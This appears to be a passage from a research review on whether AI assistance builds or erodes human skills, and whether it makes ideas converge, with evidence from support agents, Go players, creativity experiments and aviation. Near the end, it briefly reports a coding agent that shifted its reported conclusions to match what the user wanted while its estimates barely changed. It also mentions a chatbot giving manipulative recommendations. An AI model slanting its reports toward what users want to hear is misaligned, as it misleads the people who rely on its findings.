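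The size of the gain is doubtful. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages and 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working. People are unlikely to work faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent had solved the customer's problem.

The agents who improved had followed many of the AI's suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages. Caosun and Aral's model would predict the opposite, because it assumes that people learn only from the work they do themselves. Agents may have learned from trying unfamiliar replies, since they saw how the customer reacted and then had to continue the conversation. They followed only about 38% of suggestions on average, so they still had plenty of practice. However, they chose how often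 to follow the AI, and those who followed it most may have been keener to learn.

The AI also seems to have made the agents' writing more alike. The average similarity between the chats of high-skilled and low-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the AI and stayed at 0.55 without it. The low-skilled agents changed more, which suggests they were picking up good habits from their more skilled colleagues through the AI. Some of the rise could come from changes in message length, which Liu and Shu found can distort this measure.

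The best agents had less to learn from the AI, and they solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems when they used it. They still followed its suggestions more over time. This could eventually harm everyone, because the company trained the AI on the best agents' chats. If those agents stop writing their own replies, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from, much as in the loop Castro and colleagues modelled. The researchers found no sign that the AI was getting worse, but they had little data beyond five months of use.

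### Good work without lasting knowledge

People can also do much better work with an AI without learning anything detectable. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomized trial with 573 consultants at the management consulting firm BCG. Most of them had never written code. Some had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, while the others learned to use Stack Overflow and similar public resources. Each consultant then did two data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT alone could not solve them.

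The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in a prediction task. The ChatGPT users who already knew some coding matched professional data scientists in coding and statistics. But when everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

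The consultants who used ChatGPT may still have learned something, since the comparison group had practised the same tasks with other resources and both groups may have learned equally. The trial did not find that using ChatGPT eroded anyone's skills, but it covered only a few hours of work. Many people also dropped out, and only 487 of the 986 consultants handed in work on the tasks.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 participants to tell real news pictures and headlines from fakes made with AI, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and finally judged some new items alone.

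Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Rani and colleagues present this decline as a sign that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

That figure is a poor measure of lost skill because participants had used the chatbot just before each of these tests, including the first. The items at the start of each session make a better comparison, since nobody had used the chatbot when the first session began. Accuracy on those items fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could have caused even a clear decline. Tiredness could also explain why people did worse at the end of a 40-minute session than at the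 start.

The decline at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the chatbot to check the news became less watchful. This is plausible, especially because the researchers had removed the six items the chatbot misjudged, so participants never saw it make a mistake and had no chance to learn when to doubt it.

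The participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Eighteen of them were sceptical of the chatbot at first but became more confident that it was teaching them to spot fakes. The group's scores showed no such improvement.

The accountants mentioned earlier forgot routine tasks over a much longer period, after relying on non-AI software for more than a decade. The 2023 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues covered only one firm and had no comparison group of accountants who had kept doing the tasks by hand. But the case shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden for years, because nobody needed the missing knowledge while the software worked.

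### When people outgrow the help

An AI can also become less useful because its users improve. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, hired online workers to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, a fact-checking AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdicts for the other sentences and tested what kind of help people needed with these 280.

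They ran the tests in several waves. The workers' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. On the 280 difficult sentences, the value of the AI's help changed too:

| What the AI showed | Accuracy in the middle wave | Accuracy in the last wave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | No significant difference from no help |
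| Search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant difference from no help | 70.0% |

In the middle wave, people benefited from reading the evidence the AI had found, as long as they didn't see its conclusion. By the last wave, they did just as well without the evidence, and seeing the AI's full answer made them do worse. They were now clearly better than the AI at judging these sentences, so deferring to it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

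The rise from 75.1% to 82.7% cannot be attributed to the AI, because Jain and colleagues opened the last wave to everyone in the worker pool, including people who had taken part before. Some had practised with the AI, some had practised without it, and some had done fact-checking for other research teams. Practice alone could have made them better, as it did for the people who solved logic puzzles without AI. The average could also have risen without anyone improving, if the best workers were the most likely to come back.

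The middle wave almost provided the right comparison. The researchers divided workers into ten groups, nine with some form of AI help and one with none. If all ten had then taken the same test without AI, the difference between the assisted groups and the unassisted one would have given a rough estimate of the skilling effect. Instead, the researchers ran another round with AI help that was open to everyone, which mixed the groups.

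### Go players who learned from a better player

Professional Go players have used superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. From 2017, professionals could study with similar programs. They still play their matches without AI, so every match tests their unaided performance.

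In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

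Players also became more inventive. Every game eventually departs from all earlier recorded games, and after AlphaGo this happened sooner. Before AlphaGo, the first novel move in a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the program's moves. *PGD (2022)*, which presents a large dataset of professional games, found that after 2016 players matched AI moves much more often in the first 50 moves of a game, but only slightly more often after move 50. However, Shin and colleagues found improvement where memorising would not have helped much. Players made better moves when they departed from the program's choice, and when they replied to opponents who had just done so. They also improved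 in moves 21 to 50, although almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before by move 21.

These tests don't fully rule out copying, since a player could have memorised the program's second choice. But applying one of the program's ideas in an unfamiliar position is still a skill. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why the whole profession would improve so suddenly after 66 years of little change.

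Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that today's professionals train with AI every day and replicate its moves instead of developing their own style. It says that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, makes the same choice as the AI more than 37% of the time. That figure alone is not evidence of copying, because we do not know how often he would have matched the AI anyway. In Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, about 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice, though the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

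### Whether Go openings became more alike

Better evidence of convergence comes from the corners of the board, where players use standard opening sequences developed over centuries. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most common sequences made up 8% to 13% of the total. After a superhuman program became publicly available in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that players had almost never used reached 18.7%.

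Choi and colleagues also squared each sequence's share and added up the squares, a standard measure of concentration. The sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the equivalent number of equally common sequences, which fell from about 200 to about 20.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Among the customer-support agents, by contrast, the least skilled changed most. This may be because the support AI mainly passed on what the best agents already knew, while the Go programs played moves that were new to everyone. Choi and colleagues suggest that only strong players can understand such moves, because the programs don't explain them.

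Players can use the same few corner sequences and still produce a game that nobody has played before, so convergence in the corners is compatible with the greater novelty that Shin and colleagues found. A Go board has four corners, and even 20 sequences could fill them in 160,000 combinations, more than twice the number of games in Choi and colleagues' data.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and concluded instead that AI's influence was modest and brief. The variety of the first two moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and then rose moderately. Players' choice of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the yearly changes soon returned to their usual size.

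The two studies can both be right. The first two moves could stay varied while players converged on the same eight-move sequences in the corners afterwards. The return to small yearly changes doesn't show that the old variety came back, since change would also slow once players had settled on the new sequences. But Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of games and found that players in the AI era spread out slightly around familiar openings, which is evidence against a general narrowing of the game.

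His history also shows that play can become less varied without AI. After the Second World War, variety was greatest when players belonged to many small communities, and it fell as those communities merged into a few large ones. The internet probably contributed. This gradual process could explain some of the long decline before 2012, but not the sudden change in corner play in 2017.

The players may not have lost anything valuable. The new corner sequences give both sides more equal chances, so players were partly converging on better answers. They also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later stages, where they have to think for themselves. The program is so much stronger than they are that they had little unique knowledge to lose. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. At that gap, a human would expect to win fewer than one game in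 1,000. AI has made professionals stronger against human opponents, but they still have almost nothing to add to the program's advice.

### What might explain the differences

Tsipursky suggests that feedback might explain why some people learn from AI and others don't. A support agent finds out how a customer reacts to a reply, while a student who copies an answer skips the practice. This is a hypothesis, and so are three other possible explanations: whether people can see the AI's reasons, whether they are competing, and whether they still have to act alone. The cases differ on several of these at once:

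| | Time with AI or software | Unaided work afterwards | Feedback | When they worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Months | Faster | Customers' reactions | During outages |
| Go professionals | Years | Better | The program's estimates and match results | In every match |
| Consultants | Hours | No better | Unclear | In the final questions |
| News readers | Three sessions in four weeks | No better, possibly worse | The chatbot's arguments | At the start and end of each session |
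| Accountants | More than a decade | Had forgotten routine tasks | Unclear | After the firm withdrew the software |

Feedback could explain the two gains, but the news readers also had a kind of feedback. The chatbot told them whether they had judged each item correctly, yet this didn't help them judge new ones. Knowing that one picture is fake may be of little use unless people also learn which clues to look for. The support agents, by contrast, could reuse a phrase that had worked with an earlier customer.

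Seeing the AI's reasons may help as well. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making (2020)* found that Go players' decisions seemed to improve when they could see the AI's reasoning. Go programs don't give reasons in words, but a player can try a different move and see how the estimated chance of winning changes. The news readers, who could discuss each item for up to nine rounds, showed no lasting improvement. Perhaps people learn more by testing their own ideas than by reading an argument for the right answer. Reasons can also mislead. In Jain and colleagues' middle wave, workers who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong.

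Go professionals have a strong reason to learn because their income depends on beating people who study with the same programs. The news readers received the same pay however well they did. Jain and colleagues tested a milder incentive by offering some workers double pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But a bonus for one session may not motivate people as a career does, and the test measured how well people worked, not how much they learned.

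Having to act alone can't fully explain the contrast between the Go players and the accountants, though it is the simplest explanation. The news readers judged items alone in every session without improving, and the Polish doctors found fewer growths even though they regularly worked without AI. The Go players may have benefited more because they knew a match was coming and prepared for it.

There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell which of these explanations matters most. A call centre could test two of them by giving new agents the same AI, then randomly choosing which agents find out whether their customers' problems stayed solved and which work without the AI one day a week. After six months, these agents and others who had never had the AI would all handle similar chats without it. If only the agents who received feedback had improved, and the weekly day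 without AI had made no difference, that would be good evidence for Tsipursky's hypothesis.

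## Whether ideas stay alike after the AI is taken away

There is good evidence that people's ideas and writing become more alike while an AI is helping them. The evidence that they stay alike afterwards is much weaker, because it comes from experiments that were either small or very short. Professional Go players converged on the same corner openings, but they never stopped studying with the program, so we can't tell from them whether convergence lasts without it.

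### While the AI is helping

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned writers to get no help, or to be able to ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence plot idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided writers for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant how well the story suited its readers and how easily it could become a published book. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

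Doshi and Hauser also measured the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the other stories in its group, and multiplied it by 100. Stories scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories when writers could ask AI for one idea, and 0.72 points higher when they could ask for five. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 1.6 points, so AI made the stories more alike by roughly half a standard deviation. The size and even the direction of this result depend on the measure, since Liu and Shu reversed it with a common statistical correction.

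Many other experiments also suggest that using AI makes people's work more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

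*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, but from only six effect sizes. The newer estimate, 0.334, is more reliable, and publication bias does not seem to explain it. However, combining studies doesn't remove an error that many of them share. For example, if people write more when they have AI help, text length could account for some of the measured loss.

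The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, suggests that people rely more on the AI's predictable ideas when the problem is narrow.

Using different chatbots might not make people's ideas much more varied. Dolan also describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's, and adding randomness to the chatbots' output eventually produced nonsense.

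Changing what the AI does seems more promising. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having an AI write 300 plots in the roles of ten characters. People who received these plots wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an AI asked people questions about their ideas instead of supplying its own, and their ideas became more varied. Some of the convergence in other experiments therefore probably comes from giving everyone suggestions from the same narrow range.

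The Conversation's *AI may quickly generate ideas* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working with ChatGPT came up with fewer unique ideas than people working with each other. Each human partner brings different knowledge, so someone who replaces a colleague with a chatbot may lose more variety than someone who would otherwise have worked alone.

### Five days with ChatGPT, then none

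The main evidence that similarity lasts comes from *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which followed 61 university students for a month. For five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT for two creative tasks a day, while the other 30 did the same tasks alone. Everyone worked alone on the day before those five days, the day after them and day 30. In one task, students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the other, they proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. On day 30 they did only the first task, listing uses for a sponge.

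The researchers randomly assigned students to the groups and later tested both groups without AI, so any difference in creativity on those tests estimates the skilling effect. The effect was small. On day 6, the last day with ChatGPT, its users scored 39.8 for novelty and the other students scored 14.8. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the two groups scored 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

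The students had kept little or none of the gain, but they had not become less creative than the others. Former ChatGPT users scored slightly higher on all four ratings of their product proposals, as they had before the experiment began. Pulse Nigeria's *Study Shows Using AI Could Be Risky For Your Brain* (2026) nevertheless presented the study as a sign that frequent ChatGPT use may reduce creativity over time. The study's description of a "sharp decrease" in creativity on day 7 invites this mistake. That was a drop from what the students had achieved with ChatGPT's help, and it does not show whether their own ability had declined.

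The evidence of lasting harm is about similarity. The researchers measured it by cosine similarity, using an encoder called SBERT. If *A* and *B* are the lists of numbers for two answers, then:

cosine similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

The top is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but if each had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

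The average similarities were:

| | Uses for an object, no ChatGPT | Uses for an object, ChatGPT group | Product ideas, no ChatGPT | Product ideas, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2–6, one group with ChatGPT | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 | – | – |

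Most of the extra similarity disappeared once the students no longer had ChatGPT. In the first task, the gap in similarity between the groups averaged 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT, then fell to 0.03 on day 7. It was 0.06 by day 30, and Liu and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT had a lasting effect, making the students' ideas more alike.

It would be strange for the effect to double during three weeks without further sessions. The choice of objects may explain the increase, since some have more obvious uses than others. Even among students who never had ChatGPT in the experiment, average similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the object. The gap between the groups also varied from day to day while one group was using ChatGPT, so a single test with a sponge is weak evidence of how long the effect lasts.

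On day 30, former ChatGPT users also suggested uses in more categories than the other students did, 5.4 on average compared with 4.3. If the program compared whole lists, longer ones could have looked more alike whatever they contained. On day 7, when the two groups covered almost the same number of categories, the gap in similarity was only 0.03. But length may not explain everything, because former users' answers had more strings of characters in common even on day 7.

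The pairs of answers also overlap, as in the earlier example of 50 stories, so the result is less certain than it looks. If the similarity scores of pairs that share a student correlate at 0.2, the ChatGPT group's 465 pairs contain only as much information as about 37 independent pairs. A *p*-value of 0.001 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large once in 1,000 studies. If that value was calculated as though the pairs were independent, correcting for the overlap would raise it to about 0.35. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.001 or less for day 30 but describes no correction for overlapping pairs, so the data may be consistent with no effect.

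The researchers' maps of the answers are also inconclusive. In the first task, the two groups' answers were about equally spread out on day 7, but the former users' answers were less spread out on day 30. In the product task, the ChatGPT group's answers had a larger standard deviation on every day, including the days when the group used ChatGPT, but they usually covered a smaller area by another measure.

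The study justifies a larger one, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT narrows people's thinking for a month. A better test would give several hundred people ten or more objects on day 30, limit everyone to the same number of ideas, and calculate the margin of error by leaving out one person at a time.

### When everyone learns the same method

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested many more people, 1,100 across two experiments, but much sooner, in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In the first experiment, people spent two minutes thinking of creative uses for each of three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding their own, and the rest worked alone. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone thought of uses for a new object without AI.

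Neither kind of help made people's later ideas more original or more numerous. In some cases the ideas became less varied, and the researchers attribute this lasting effect to the AI's strategies. People given a strategy still have to come up with the ideas themselves, but a strategy is easier to reuse than a specific idea. A suggestion to make a swing from a tyre is of little use when the next object is a pair of trousers. Advice to combine the object with something else works for both, and everyone who follows it may search for ideas in the same way.

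An AI coach that withholds answers could therefore keep people practising while still making their ideas more alike. The same might be true of a human teacher who gives a whole class one method. The experiment had no group that received the strategies from a person or a printed sheet, so it can't show whether the effect was specific to AI. The last test also came only a minute or so after the strategies, so people may just have had them fresh in mind.

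In the second experiment, people tried to find a word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". AI help improved their results while they had it, but people who had received guidance later did worse alone than people who had never had AI. This result suggests a possible loss of skill as well as variety.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found some carry-over when they combined the few studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had used AI. They call this evidence preliminary. It supports the idea that AI can influence what people think of later, but there is too little of it to show how long the influence lasts or how much repeated use strengthens it.

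### Essays and articles since ChatGPT

Records of real writing cover years instead of days, but they rarely show how much of a text its author wrote. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and Reddit stories. According to SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variation in writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was linked to further changes over time.

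The researchers also had three language models rewrite thousands of texts by people, which reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. The meaning usually changed very little, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the originals. If everyone in an office polished their emails with a chatbot, the emails could therefore become very similar in style, even if the staff still had different things to say.

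College application essays may have become more varied in their words but less varied in their ideas. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, reports this pattern in a comparison of essays by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. Losing variety in ideas is more worrying than losing it in style, since applicants write these essays to show how they differ from one another. A measure of vocabulary alone could miss the change.

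Even so, the essays don't show that the applicants had started to think alike. Some may have asked a chatbot for a story about overcoming adversity and submitted its answer. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev compared human essays with ChatGPT essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional ChatGPT essay. If applicants submit enough AI-written essays, the variety of ideas will fall even if the applicants' own thinking hasn't changed.

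### AI text or changed minds

Academic papers show how much of a change in language can come from AI text. Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study that found 454 words appearing unusually often in abstracts in 2024. About 190 words had appeared unusually often during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly nouns such as "mask" and "lockdown", because scientists were writing about new subjects. The 2024 words were mainly verbs and adjectives that reveal little about a paper's subject. The study's researchers estimated from these words that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts, as Times Higher Education reported in *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

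*How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the share of papers using "underscore" at least six times rose more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025, though very few papers used it that often in 2022. A scientist who had picked up the word from colleagues might use it once or twice, so six uses in one paper suggest that an AI wrote or edited much of it.

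AI text alone could reduce variation in style. If an AI rewrites 13.5% of abstracts and halves the variance of their style, while the average style stays the same and nobody else changes how they write, the overall variance falls by 0.135 × 0.5, or about 7%. A larger fall could mean that people had begun to imitate the AI, or that more of them were using it than estimated. The second explanation is hard to exclude because 13.5% is a minimum.

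News articles have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes a study by Juzek that tracked 20 words that AI systems favour in each of 34 languages. The words became more common in the news in 26 of the languages, and the average increase was 15.1%. Journalists may have picked up the words from reading AI text, or used AI to write or translate some of the articles.

Speech is better evidence than writing that people themselves have changed, because they can't paste AI text into an ordinary conversation. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation. People who never use a chatbot could have learned these words from articles or friends. But a shared vocabulary is only a minor form of homogenization, since people who use the same words can still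 disagree.

There is some evidence that AI can also influence opinions. Particle News' *Study finds AI tools shift opinions* describes an experiment in which people echoed a model's positions after using it to help them write. This is closer to a change in what people think. If many people use models with the same slant, their opinions could converge. But people also adopt opinions from newspapers and friends, and a shift measured soon after writing may not last.

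Research methods are an exception to the general pattern, at least when AI agents do the research. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex data that 73 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of its reports that found support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. AI agents can therefore use varied methods and still reach the same conclusion because their users gave them the same instruction. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* did not test whether scientists who work with such agents later choose less varied methods themselves.

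Universities have both coursework and supervised exams, so they could help to distinguish AI-written text from changes in students' own thinking. They could compare essays on similar questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, as the ALEKS researchers did with supervised and unsupervised mathematics tests. If coursework had become more alike but exam essays had not, AI text would be the likely explanation. If exam essays had also become more alike, especially among heavy AI users, that would suggest that students' own ideas had changed. To find out whether AI had caused the change, a university would still have to give AI to randomly chosen classes for a term, then set every class the same supervised essay months later.

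## Ways of keeping skill and independent judgement

Most proposed remedies for skill loss and converging ideas make people do some of the thinking themselves. Researchers have usually tested these remedies in a single session, so there is much more evidence that they change how people work that day than there is that they preserve skill for months.

### Judging separately and combining the answers

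The most direct way to keep people's judgement independent is to withhold the AI's answer from them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

Let *h* be each person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. If all their errors are independent, then:

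accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two terms cover cases where only the person or only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with whichever is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right about 83% of the time and needs a second person for 38% of cases.

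In practice, human and AI errors overlap, because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person chose correctly 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% if it was wrong. By contrast, people who received AI advice switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

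Applied to the 100 scans from the earlier example, those rates give:

| | Scans | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 7.5 | 15.6 |
| Only the first person right | 12 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **about 75** | **about 79** |

The gap of four scans is close to the average in the ten datasets, where the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. The tree is more accurate because it uses more of the AI's right answers, but it loses more of the knowledge that only people have. Its advantage also depends on people being poor at taking advice. It would have offered no improvement over the person in the earlier example who followed most of the AI's good advice and scored 80.

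The tree adds considerable work. It required a second person in between 20% of cases (experts looking for growths in colonoscopies) and 49% (people looking for fake hotel reviews). Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for this role, because a weak second person can leave the first worse off than ordinary AI advice would. In breast screening, where two radiologists may already read every scan, the tree could reduce the work instead.

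The tree should help preserve skill, because the first reader gets as much practice as they would without AI. Their mistakes also can't become more like the AI's. However, the researchers tested the tree by recombining decisions that people had already made, so nobody worked under it. There is no evidence yet that it preserves skill over months. People might also become less careful if they knew that an AI and a colleague could catch their mistakes.

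### Thinking before seeing the advice

A less demanding approach shows people the AI's advice only after they have had a chance to think. Psychologists call this "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people in an online session of about 15 minutes. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

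| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Think-first designs | 57% | 27% |

The think-first designs preserved much more of what people knew than immediate advice did, without reducing overall accuracy. But people still caught only about half as many of the AI's errors as they would have alone. The people who liked a design most also tended to do worst when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily choose a bad one.

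The benefit of cognitive forcing varies between people and tasks. De Jong cites findings that it helps people who enjoy difficult thinking most, and that people engage with it when they feel able to solve the problem but otherwise fall back on the AI. It may not suit long conversations. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), timely warnings made people less likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative recommendations, but cognitive forcing had no detectable benefit.

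In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried a more flexible design with 398 people, who wrote an essay about the four-day working week. For one group, the assistant offered only guidance until the draft contained a position and a supporting argument. After that, it could also write text. Passages copied word for word from the AI made up 27% of this group's essays on average, compared with 47% for people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start. The group that began with guidance also spent about five minutes longer writing and reported more effort.

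Everyone then searched without AI help for errors in eight AI-written passages. The group that had to think first finished in 17 minutes, against 22 for the ordinary chatbot group, but was not significantly more accurate. Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking gave people a better understanding of the subject, which made checking faster. This doesn't fit the group that wrote without any AI, which took 21 minutes despite having done all the thinking itself.

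The experiment also offers little evidence that thinking first keeps people's work varied. By one measure, the essays in all the groups were about equally varied, including those written with an ordinary chatbot. Essays written entirely by the AI were much more alike. But the ordinary chatbot moved the average essay closer to the AI's typical content than the think-first design did.

According to de Jong, it is still unclear whether such designs preserve skill over months, because researchers have mostly tested them in single sessions. Trattner proposes a longer test. People would practise checking claims with an AI that shows its answer first, with an AI that shows the evidence first, or without AI, and some would not practise at all. One or two weeks later, they would all judge new claims without AI. This would not show whether any benefit lasted for months, so Trattner also recommends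 later tests for tools that people use repeatedly at work.

Think-first designs also have to be practical and effective at work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people tried six ways of slowing down a chatbot. They felt more ownership of their writing, but the work took longer and felt harder. de Jong points out that an employer under pressure may buy a faster tool instead. People may also learn to click through the prompts without thinking, or come to depend on them and stop questioning the AI when no prompt appears.

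### Practising without the AI

Aviation regulators faced this problem long before chatbots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. RASG-PA's safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations* cites an airline industry survey in which a significant number of pilots reported that their manual skills had deteriorated. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low, and to include manual flying in training. The European regulator, EASA, gives similar advice.

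The FAA (2022) advises against fixed practice quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It prefers to let the captain judge when conditions are suitable. That makes sense for safety, since a quota might push a tired crew to fly by hand in bad weather. However, if practice is left to their discretion, pilots who feel rusty could avoid manual flying and end up practising least.

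Practice also has to exercise the skill that is fading. Flying by hand for ten minutes on a clear day may do little to maintain navigation and the other thinking skills that pilots seem to lose most.

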